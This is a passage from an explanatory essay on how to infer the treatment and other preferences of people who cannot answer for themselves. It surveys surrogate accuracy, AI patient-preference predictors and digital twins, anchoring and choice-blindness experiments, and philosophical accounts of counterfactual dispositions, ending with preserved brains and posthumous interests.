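The most direct evidence is an advance directive, a document stating which treatments someone would want if they could no longer decide. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises. Doctors may also not learn of a patient's wishes, even when those wishes are clear. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

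People's stated preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine revised at least one stated preference over five rounds of scenarios. They may have changed their minds, or the scenarios may have helped them notice what they already wanted, and the revisions would look the same either way.

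### How well relatives guess

When an unconscious patient has no advance directive, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would want. Researchers cannot check a relative's guess against the patient's present wishes, so they test pairs of people who can both still answer. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask one person which treatments they would want, and separately ask the other to predict those answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

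Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Relatives and other surrogates predicted about 68 per cent of choices correctly. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those appointed by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

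It isn't clear that discussing a patient's preferences beforehand helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make relatives less likely to admit that they don't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and another in which it helped to hear the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

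High agreement can also be misleading if nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* posed four stroke scenarios to 200 pairs, and the surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time. In the first scenario, which offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, they were right 96 per cent of the time. Yet 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met them could have done slightly better by always guessing yes. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

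κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Since 97.5 per cent of the surrogates also said yes, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the fourth scenario, kappa was −0.02.

Surrogates can make mistakes without ignoring the patient's wishes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some errors may have occurred because partners differed in how willing they were to take risks.

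### Statistics about similar people

If relatives often do little better than a guess based on what most people want, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very crude rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are probably higher than usual because these scenarios were relatively easy.

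The rule uses no information about the patient except the prognosis. But equal average accuracy doesn't show that relatives know nothing useful, because relatives and the rule may be wrong about different people. In one survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said that they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, but a husband may know that his wife would want this.

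Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and record each person's age, religion, education, health, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want.

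*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. Three models used data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the person's partner, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. The comparison with partners is more informative than the accuracy figure because it doesn't depend on how hard the question was.

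### A model of one person

Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further, on material from a single patient. This could include emails, medical records, social media posts, questionnaires and choices in specially designed experiments. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision, for example whether to involve her family.

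Nobody had built such a system in 2024, and the tests since then cover only parts of the idea:

- NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype that learns what matters to someone from their responses to scenarios. It agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time, but they were all able to answer for themselves.
- In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of the treatment choices of 50 simulated patients, whom the researchers had based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer.
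- *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of one person's decisions about who should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right up to 82 per cent of the time.

The kidney result shows that a few examples can contain useful information about an individual that a language model fails to use. The researchers put the examples in the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning it, so the result doesn't refute Earp and colleagues. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital has yet successfully used any preference predictor in practice.

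*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor can't be worth having. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, people can use it without a predictor, and if they don't, a predictor trained on them won't help. The second claim assumes that a model can't infer much about a question from material that never mentions it, and researchers have tested this assumption on a large scale.

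### Simulating a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The table shows how often the simulation matched people's answers to a long-running social survey. Its figures come from a revised version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5.

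| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation using demographic data | 60.4% |
| Simulation using the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation using the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews contained explicit answers to only about one question in ten, but some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A model can therefore learn something about a person from records that don't contain the answer, though it is much harder to infer whether someone would want a feeding tube than whether they have a supervisor.

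The simulations did worse when people's choices had consequences, as in the games, where players decided how much money to share or contribute to a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic data alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the two-hour interview did not improve the predictions. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, which suggests that there were stable individual differences that a better method could detect.

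In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They built "digital twins" of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
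|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic data | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and adding the 500 answers to demographic data barely improved it. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, as are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual, because a model can achieve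 one by predicting typical scores.

The two studies differ on whether simulations mostly reflect the person or the model. The answers from Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The answers from Park and colleagues' best simulations matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and a generic simulation's 64 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, an older model, but several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The questions may also contribute to the difference, since Peng and colleagues tested many new situations, while Park and colleagues mostly asked about familiar attitudes and circumstances.

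### Right about the group, wrong about the patient

A simulation can describe a population well and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients want resuscitation. A predictor that predicts yes for everyone is right about 70 of them, but makes the group look unanimous. One that predicts yes for 70 patients picked at random and no for the other 30 matches the group's 70–30 split, but on average it is right about only 58 patients, 49 who want resuscitation and nine who don't.

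Existing simulations make errors at both levels. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations had 70 per cent of the real spread in survey answers, and that adding the interview and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. Even with this information, the simulations typically exaggerated the effects of five psychological experiments almost fivefold.

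A company testing advertisements may only need accurate predictions about a group, but a doctor needs a correct answer about one patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that interviews like those used by Park and colleagues might make a predictor about 85 per cent accurate, much better than most relatives. But the 85 per cent, which comes from an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. By that measure, the best simulation in the table above scores 72.8 / 79.5, or 92 per cent, even though it gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The 68 per cent for relatives is the share of predictions that were correct, so the two figures aren't comparable.

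### Would a prediction respect the patient?

Some critics say that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect the patient's autonomy. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that a decision on her behalf should rest on her own reasons and values, not on what people of her age and religion tend to want. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, replied that a fine-tuned model might still reproduce views common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. The digital twins show that the worry is realistic, at least for models that receive personal information only in their instructions.

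Critics also object that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband remembers his wife saying that she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors will take this seriously even if he never understood why. This is a good reply if the prediction is based on a similar statement by the patient, such as an old email about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke. It is weaker if the prediction only combines many small clues, because it then doesn't pass on something the patient said, as the husband does.

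A patient may also care how others reach the decision. She might be happy for her husband to guess but hate the idea of an algorithm reading her messages. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what information it may use. Their 2024 paper takes no position on whether to use one for the many patients who never said whether they wanted it. Many people may want their family to decide because they think their family knows their wishes. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know.

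### Patients who can still answer

All these methods are for patients who can't speak for themselves, but doctors can be wrong about which patients those are. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study in which Owen and colleagues used fMRI to scan a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. During the scan, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task produced brain activity like that of healthy volunteers, although she had shown no response at the bedside.

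In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Monti and colleagues describe one patient who answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. The researchers could check his answers because the questions were about facts, such as his father's name.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI, electrodes on the scalp, or both to test whether 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres could follow commands mentally. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed them in these tests, for example by repeatedly imagining opening and closing a hand. The true rate could be quite different, because the patients weren't a random sample and the rate ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across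 the centres.

Failing the test is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Among the 112 patients who responded visibly, only 38 per cent passed. The tasks are demanding, since a patient has to understand the instructions, remember them and concentrate for several minutes. Suppose that 40 of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that the test detects 38 per cent of them and never gives a false positive. It would find about 15 and miss 25, so about 29 per cent of the 85 patients who failed could follow commands.

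The patients who passed were still producing behaviour, because imagining tennis on request is an action, even though it moves no muscles and only a machine can detect it. They responded deliberately, unlike the people in the experiments who looked at snacks without making choices. The studies show that an observer can find behaviour that a bedside examination misses, but not that anyone can infer preferences without behaviour. They also do not help with people who can no longer respond at all, including the dead.

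The same code could in principle let a patient answer questions about treatment. Her own answer might be better evidence than any prediction, but nobody could check it the way Monti and colleagues checked an answer about a father's name. Doctors would also need to know that she understood her condition and the alternatives, which is hard to establish with yes-or-no questions.

### A predicted choice and a preference

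The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim to identify exactly what a patient would choose or what best fits the patient's values. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues agree that it should look for the treatment that best fits the patient's values. They give the example of a patient who would have refused a drug given by drip because of a morbid fear of needles. They don't think doctors should withhold the drug for that reason once the patient is unconscious.

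The most accurate prediction of a patient's choice may therefore not be the one that best serves the patient's preferences. Suppose that ten of 100 patients want the drug but would refuse it because of the needle. A system that predicted every choice correctly would advise doctors to withhold the drug from all ten. A system that recommended it for them would serve their preferences better, but would score ten percentage points lower in a test that compared its predictions with their choices. The studies of relatives, the Swiss predictor and the digital twins all used tests of this kind.

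These systems learn part of a person's policy, in the sense used earlier, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even the full policy doesn't determine what the person wants. Someone has to decide whether the patient's fear of needles is one of their preferences or an obstacle to them. Most people would call it an obstacle, but other fears are harder to classify. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as no better than death. One doctor might see that rating as a deeply held value, and another might see it as a fear that would fade with experience. A system could perfectly predict that a patient would refuse treatment without showing which doctor is right.

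Some mistakes are easier to identify because they concern facts. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues point out that people often know little about how many patients survive resuscitation, so their stated choices may not match what they want. A man who asks for resuscitation may do so only because he thinks it usually works. While he can still answer, a doctor can tell him the survival rate and ask again. A predictor trained on answers from people with the same false belief would reproduce their mistake.

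Making the simulated person more rational won't reliably solve this problem. In Park and colleagues' games, the simulations' choices were already closer than real people's to the ones that earn the most money, and neither richer information nor fine-tuning corrected this. Some of the real players may have misunderstood the rules, but others probably gave money away to be fair. A model that treats every such gift as an error would remove generosity as well as mistakes.

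## What a person would have chosen: the role of counterfactuals

When doctors ask what an unconscious patient would have chosen, they are asking a counterfactual question: what would have happened if something had been different? Such questions arise for any account that allows people to have preferences they never act on. Suppose the woman at the bakery has never bought, refused or mentioned a pear tart. If she prefers it to cake, that is presumably because she would choose the tart if offered both. The counterfactual remains even if we treat preferences as mental states. If we identify those states by their causal role, as Beck suggests, that role includes what they would make her do in situations that may never arise.

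### Three uses of "would"

People use these counterfactuals for at least three purposes:

- To fill in the unobserved part of a policy, such as whether she would still buy cake if the price doubled.
- To credit someone with preferences when they can't act. A sleeping woman still prefers health to illness, since she would say so if somebody woke her. People make similar claims about the paralysed and the dead.
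- To correct mistakes. Sam, who took wasabi for avocado, would have refused it after reading the label.

An observer can check a prediction about prices by waiting for the bakery to raise them, and a claim about a sleeper by waking her. A correction, however, ranks one choice above another. Sam's full policy already covers what Sam would choose after reading the label, so the observer adds something only by deciding that this choice counts for more than the one Sam makes before reading it. Few people would object in this case, but asking what the woman would choose if she were less impulsive makes the normative assumption that her impulse is a defect.

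### The answer given and the correct answer

In an online exchange about how to define human preferences, Vladimir Nesov described a person as a system of counterfactual reactions, most of which never happen. Someone with a complete physical description of a person could in principle work out how that person would answer any question. Nesov thought these answers were easy to define, but that it was hard to define the correct answer, which may differ from both the answers the person gives and those they would give.

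People's answers differ from their preferences partly because the questions are too simple. Nesov thought preferences are ultimately between whole histories of the world, or complete strategies for acting in it, and nobody could read a question that spelled these out, let alone answer it. A yes-or-no question in English leaves out most of the detail. People also make mistakes. Someone who realises she answered wrongly usually doesn't want that answer to count, so a definition of preference that made every answer correct would go against her wishes.

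The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about addition. Someone who understands addition still makes mistakes, and would die before finishing a sum with long enough numbers. So she would not always give the right answer, even though she knows the rule.

Nesov's opponent replied that whims are all anyone can observe, and doubted that there is only one way to turn them into a consistent ranking. Suppose someone chooses cake over tart, tart over pear, and pear over cake. Dismissing any one of these choices as a mistake leaves a consistent ranking, but each of the three rankings has a different favourite. To call one choice noise, Nesov would need at least a concept of what separates signal from noise. The opponent asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov offered no method for separating signal from noise, and maintained only that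 noise doesn't become part of the signal just because nobody can yet remove it.

Both comparisons seem too simple. Preferences seem to fall somewhere between arithmetic, which has a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's answers, and market prices, which may be only the outcome of trading. Sam's mouthful of wasabi was clearly a mistake, but none of the choices among cake, tart and pear is obviously wrong.

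### One question at a time

Armstrong proposed learning preferences from "one-step hypotheticals". Only a few of a person's preferences are active at any moment. Someone writing an essay isn't thinking about politics or music, but a question could bring her views on either to mind. Armstrong suggests that people form judgements within small mental models, such as a picture of which friends are sleeping together and who knows about it. A judgement compares two sets of possibilities in the model. Its sign shows which set the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly she prefers it. Someone who values honesty might judge an affair to be worse if a friend has a false belief about it.

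A hypothetical is any short event that would make her form such a judgement, like a question from a friend, an email or something on television. She doesn't have to answer out loud. Nobody could try every possible event, so an AI would have to estimate the resulting judgements.

Armstrong requires each event to be short and the first of its kind within a limited period, such as a week, in order to record the person's values without changing them. In a long series of questions, earlier ones could influence later answers, and an AI that chose the series could steer her. Ten questions can be asked in 3,628,800 orders, and each order might leave her with different views. Under Armstrong's rule, each question comes first in its own hypothetical, so there are only ten reactions to estimate.

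The questions can still be new to the person, such as Armstrong's example of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He describes asking such questions as a first, minimal step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The one-step version covers only what she would think on first meeting a problem, without assuming she is any smarter.

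A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up their minds on the spot. Armstrong thought they did a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict one another more often than answers to familiar questions do, depending on wording and timing. But he didn't expect them to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

### Prices from a social security number

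Psychologists and economists have measured how large such contradictions can be. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

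The digits had a large effect. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The students seemed to know how the goods in each category compared but not how much each was worth to them.

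Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than one exact price. A student whose range for ordinary wine runs from $5 to $30 could accept or refuse a bottle at $25. If she accepts, she will also pay at least $25 for a better wine, to stay consistent with her first answer. Someone who remembered all her choices and tried to be consistent would never contradict herself, even if the first choice was arbitrary. Consistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence that she had a preference before anyone asked.

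Unfamiliarity with the goods doesn't fully explain the effect. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise, so they knew what they were pricing. The researchers asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear noises of various lengths. The average was 40 cents for people asked about 10 cents, 60 cents for those asked about 50 cents, and 44 cents for those asked neither question.

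Armstrong's rule would exclude the 40- and 60-cent figures, because an earlier question influenced the answers in both groups. The 44-cent figure looks more like a first reaction, but those people had seen that a computer would draw the payments from a range of 5 to 100 cents, which may have influenced them too. An AI could also put a misleading number in the question itself, and a one-step limit wouldn't prevent that.

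The results are less damaging if preferences are only rankings, since the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits. But money belongs in the ranking too. At $30, the average student in the top fifth would buy the keyboard and the average student in the bottom fifth would not. An assistant that shops for people has to make this comparison between a product and money. If a student's range includes $30, she may not yet have a preference between the keyboard and the money, in which case her ranking is incomplete.

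### Reversals and invented reasons

A different problem is that two reasonable ways of asking can lead to opposite choices. Ariely and colleagues describe a study with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more highly, while people who compared them side by side preferred the second. This is probably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison.

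Both versions are one-step hypotheticals. A side-by-side comparison gives people more information about the jobs, which is a reason to trust it, but it may also make them focus on whatever is easiest to compare. Someone still has to decide which format better reveals what people care about.

Asking people for their reasons may not help. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

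Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the detection rate to at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. In some, participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their reasons for the original choice. In others, they gave reasons that still fitted the original choice, such as praising a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn face.

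The same group later swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed the swap no more than half the time.

The original choices in these experiments may still have been meaningful. People may really have found one face more attractive and then forgotten which, especially since nothing depended on the answer. Their explanations are less reliable evidence. If an observer asked people for their reasons to distinguish considered choices from slips, they would sometimes fluently defend an option they had rejected seconds earlier.

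### Preferences discovered with practice

Some economists reply that people discover their preferences through practice, and that most experiments test people before they have had enough of it. On this view, someone who has bought a hundred bottles of wine knows what a bottle is worth to her, and a random number won't change that. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, set out this argument and tried to reproduce the social security result in a laboratory. They gave students random numbers and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell various goods, including cordless keyboards, which the earlier study had also used.

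| Random number or digits | Highest buying price (Ariely and colleagues) | Lowest selling price (Fudenberg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16 | $39 |
| Second fifth | $27 | $50 |
| Middle fifth | $29 | $52 |
| Fourth fifth | $35 | $38 |
| Highest fifth | $56 | $47 |

Across the six goods, the correlation between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. The effects were no stronger when Fudenberg and colleagues asked for buying prices, and they found no effect for simple lotteries. A larger experiment with bottles of wine, published in 2020, also did not produce the effect. The $16-to-$56 gap is therefore a poor guide to how unstable people's valuations usually are.

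These replications don't show that practice made the prices stable, because they didn't compare experienced buyers with beginners. Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a good did not reduce the effect in their experiments. A person can also settle on a price without having discovered it, simply by remembering an arbitrary first answer. A better test would start similar people from different numbers and give them plenty of practice. If their prices converged, they would seem to be discovering something that didn't depend on the starting number.

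The same test applies to tastes. Suppose someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae, and likes them. She may already have had a settled way of forming tastes that would have led her to like them in nearly any normal circumstances, whether she first ate them in a restaurant or at a friend's house, even though it is odd to say that she always preferred them to rice. An assistant could reasonably rely on that counterfactual fact before she had ever tried them. If she would like them only when nobody told her what they were, the assistant would have much less basis for inferring a preference.

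### When the test changes what it tests

Besides the variation in people's answers, counterfactuals raise a logical difficulty that affects even someone with perfectly stable preferences. Imagining a test of her preferences may require imagining her as different from how she is. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope named the error of overlooking this the conditional fallacy.

Philosophers have studied it most closely for dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. The simplest account is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three ways in which this can fail, each with a counterpart for preferences:

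| Kind of failure | Physical example | Example with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: the test creates or removes the disposition | A dead wire has a device attached that makes it live whenever something touches it | A woman has no desire for cake until someone asks if she wants some |
| Mask: something blocks the result | A fragile glass wouldn't break if struck, because of its packing | A paralysed patient wants water but can't ask for it |
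| Mimic: something else produces the result | A foam dish wouldn't break by itself, but a man who hates the sound it makes would tear it apart | A guest asks for more soup only to please the cook |

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis concludes that it is still fragile, because it is identical to other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. He assumes that a disposition depends on a thing's internal makeup and the laws of nature. By the same reasoning, two people with identical brains have the same preferences, even if one is locked in a cell and can never act on them.

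Lewis's repair is to hold the inside fixed. Something has a disposition to respond to s with r if it has an internal property B such that

if s happened, and the thing kept B for long enough, then s and B together would cause r.

The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile under the repaired account, because it would break if it were struck and kept its structure. Similarly, the woman's preference would depend on how she would answer if the question left the relevant part of her brain unchanged. This handles questions that create a desire. It also gives a reason for Armstrong's limit, since a short, isolated question is less likely to change what it is supposed to measure.

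The revised analysis still fails for masks and mimics. A fragile glass protected by packing would keep its structure when struck and still not break. Lewis suggests a more specific definition, for instance that a fragile thing is one that would break without packing, through a direct and standard process. This works easily for the paralysed patient, because everyone agrees that paralysis, like packing, only stops the disposition from showing. It also rules out the guest who asks for soup out of politeness, since that isn't the standard way a preference leads to a request. But for the woman at the bakery, we would still have to decide whether impulse interferes with her preference or is part of it, which is the original problem. Nesov's opponent would say that "standard process" is just another name for the signal.

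Another account, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, allows for degrees. A thing is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it. This fits people well, since their answers vary with the wording and the time of day. Suppose the woman would choose health in 80 per cent of the possible situations at noon and 20 per cent of those at the bakery door. If 90 per cent of all the situations are at noon and the rest are at the bakery door, she would choose health in 74 per cent of them. If only 10 per cent are at noon, she would choose it in 26 per cent. Somebody therefore has to decide which situations to include and how to weight them before the account can be applied.

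### A better-informed self

Philosophers and AI researchers often define a person's true preferences as those she would have if she were better informed or had thought for longer. Definitions that use these idealised preferences are especially prone to the conditional fallacy. Suppose a woman wants a map because she doesn't know the way to the station. A fully informed version of her would know the way and not want a map, but the actual woman needs one.

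A common fix is to treat the informed version as an adviser and ask what she would want the actual woman to have. She would recommend the map. Some philosophers think this approach makes a closely related error. For example, an adviser who has learned everything relevant about wine may have lost the taste for the cheap wine that the actual woman enjoys. She would give bad advice if she recommended what she would drink herself, but to allow for the actual woman's tastes, she needs to know which of them to respect and which to treat as ignorance.

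Idealising further makes this worse, because there is no single way to make someone wiser. Which arguments she finds convincing may depend on their order and her mood when she hears them, so two equally careful idealisations could end with different values. Defenders of the approach answer that an AI could act only where the idealisations agree. They also point out that having several acceptable answers is different from having none. Nearly every version of the woman would prefer an ordinary healthy life to an early death, and an assistant can do a lot of good with that much agreement. We don't know how much people's idealised preferences would agree about less obvious matters.

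### A brain that has stopped

The hardest case for counterfactual preferences is a preserved brain, which keeps its structure but no longer functions. Preserving that structure seems technically possible. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes in 2016 and 2018 for a method that keeps the microscopic anatomy of whole animal brains intact, though nobody can restart a brain treated this way.

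Stopping a brain's electrical activity doesn't by itself erase what makes someone who they are. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until this activity stops. Patients generally wake with their long-term memories and personality intact. So have some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on activity that a preserved brain would lose.

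Researchers agree less about how much the structure alone contains. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The respondents didn't agree on which features matter most. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which worms kept a learned behaviour after scientists froze and revived them. Nobody has independently repeated it, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

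It seems natural to say that a patient still prefers health to illness while her brain is inactive during surgery, since she would say so on waking. The same reasoning could be applied to the preserved brain, but "what she would say" could then mean several things. Suppose a woman died a few hours after a bitter quarrel with her brother, and the preservation kept her older memories but not her memory of the quarrel. Her family wants to know who should have her house.

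| Question | Her answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What would she have chosen last week, after the quarrel? | Her sister | She was angry with her brother |
| What would a simulation of the preserved brain choose? | Her brother | It has no memory of the quarrel |
| What would she choose if doctors restarted her brain today? | Neither | She needs somewhere to live |

In the question about last week, the only change is that somebody asks her about the house. On Lewis's approach to counterfactuals, everything before that moment stays as it was, including her body, her mood and what she knew. The preserved brain is only evidence about the answer, as a letter would be, and it is missing a crucial fact.

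Researchers could use a simulation to learn how the preserved structure would respond to a question. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes the aim as a copy of one particular brain that could learn, adapt and respond like the original. Such a copy would go far beyond a language model trained on her messages. It would suit Armstrong's method well, because researchers could return the simulation to the same starting state before every question. But they would have to supply whatever the preservation lost, such as her mood and her most recent thoughts, and decide what to tell her about her situation. These choices could change her answers, and the preserved structure wouldn't show which answer was right.

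Restarting the brain is the most direct way to find out what she wants, but it is also a fink, meaning that the test changes what it is supposed to measure. Being alive again would give her new needs, and her answer would be about those. The repair might change her too. *Why This Biotech Company Is Keeping Bodiless Human Brains Alive* (Prada, 2026) describes a company that connects donated brains to tubes and pumps within hours of the donor's death. Keeping tissue alive is still a long way from reviving someone who can answer a question.

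Which question to ask depends on the decision. When deciding about the house, the family should probably go by what she would have chosen last week, unless they think she would soon have forgiven her brother. In that case, they are already idealising her preferences. Someone deciding how to treat her after a revival should care more about what she would want once awake.

Lewis's account clarifies the disagreement. After the quarrel, some state of her brain made her favour her sister. If the preserved brain has lost that state, it no longer has the disposition, and holding its present structure fixed can't restore it. If the state remains, the brain may still have the disposition even though it can't respond to anything.

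Without some limit on these counterfactuals, almost anything would have preferences, since even a heap of suitable atoms would answer questions if someone assembled it into a woman. The limit should depend on how much of the answer comes from the brain and how much from whoever repairs it. One test is to imagine applying the same repair to different brains. The brains would be supplying the information if their answers differed in the way the original people did, but the answer would come from the repair if every brain then favoured the brother.

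### Do the dead have preferences?

One view is that a dead person had preferences but no longer has any, because there is nobody left to have them. Another is that the preferences persist in some sense and that people can still satisfy or frustrate them. Philosophers usually approach this through the related question of whether anything that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for them.

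In *Value after death*, Frugé (2022) defends the view that for something to have value for a person at a given time, the person need not be alive then but must have been alive at some earlier time. In one of his cases, Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, is on holiday on a remote island while her life's work collapses in stages from Friday to Monday. A shark kills her on Sunday, before any of the news arrives. It seems arbitrary to say that Saturday's losses harm her but Monday's do not, since she knew about neither.

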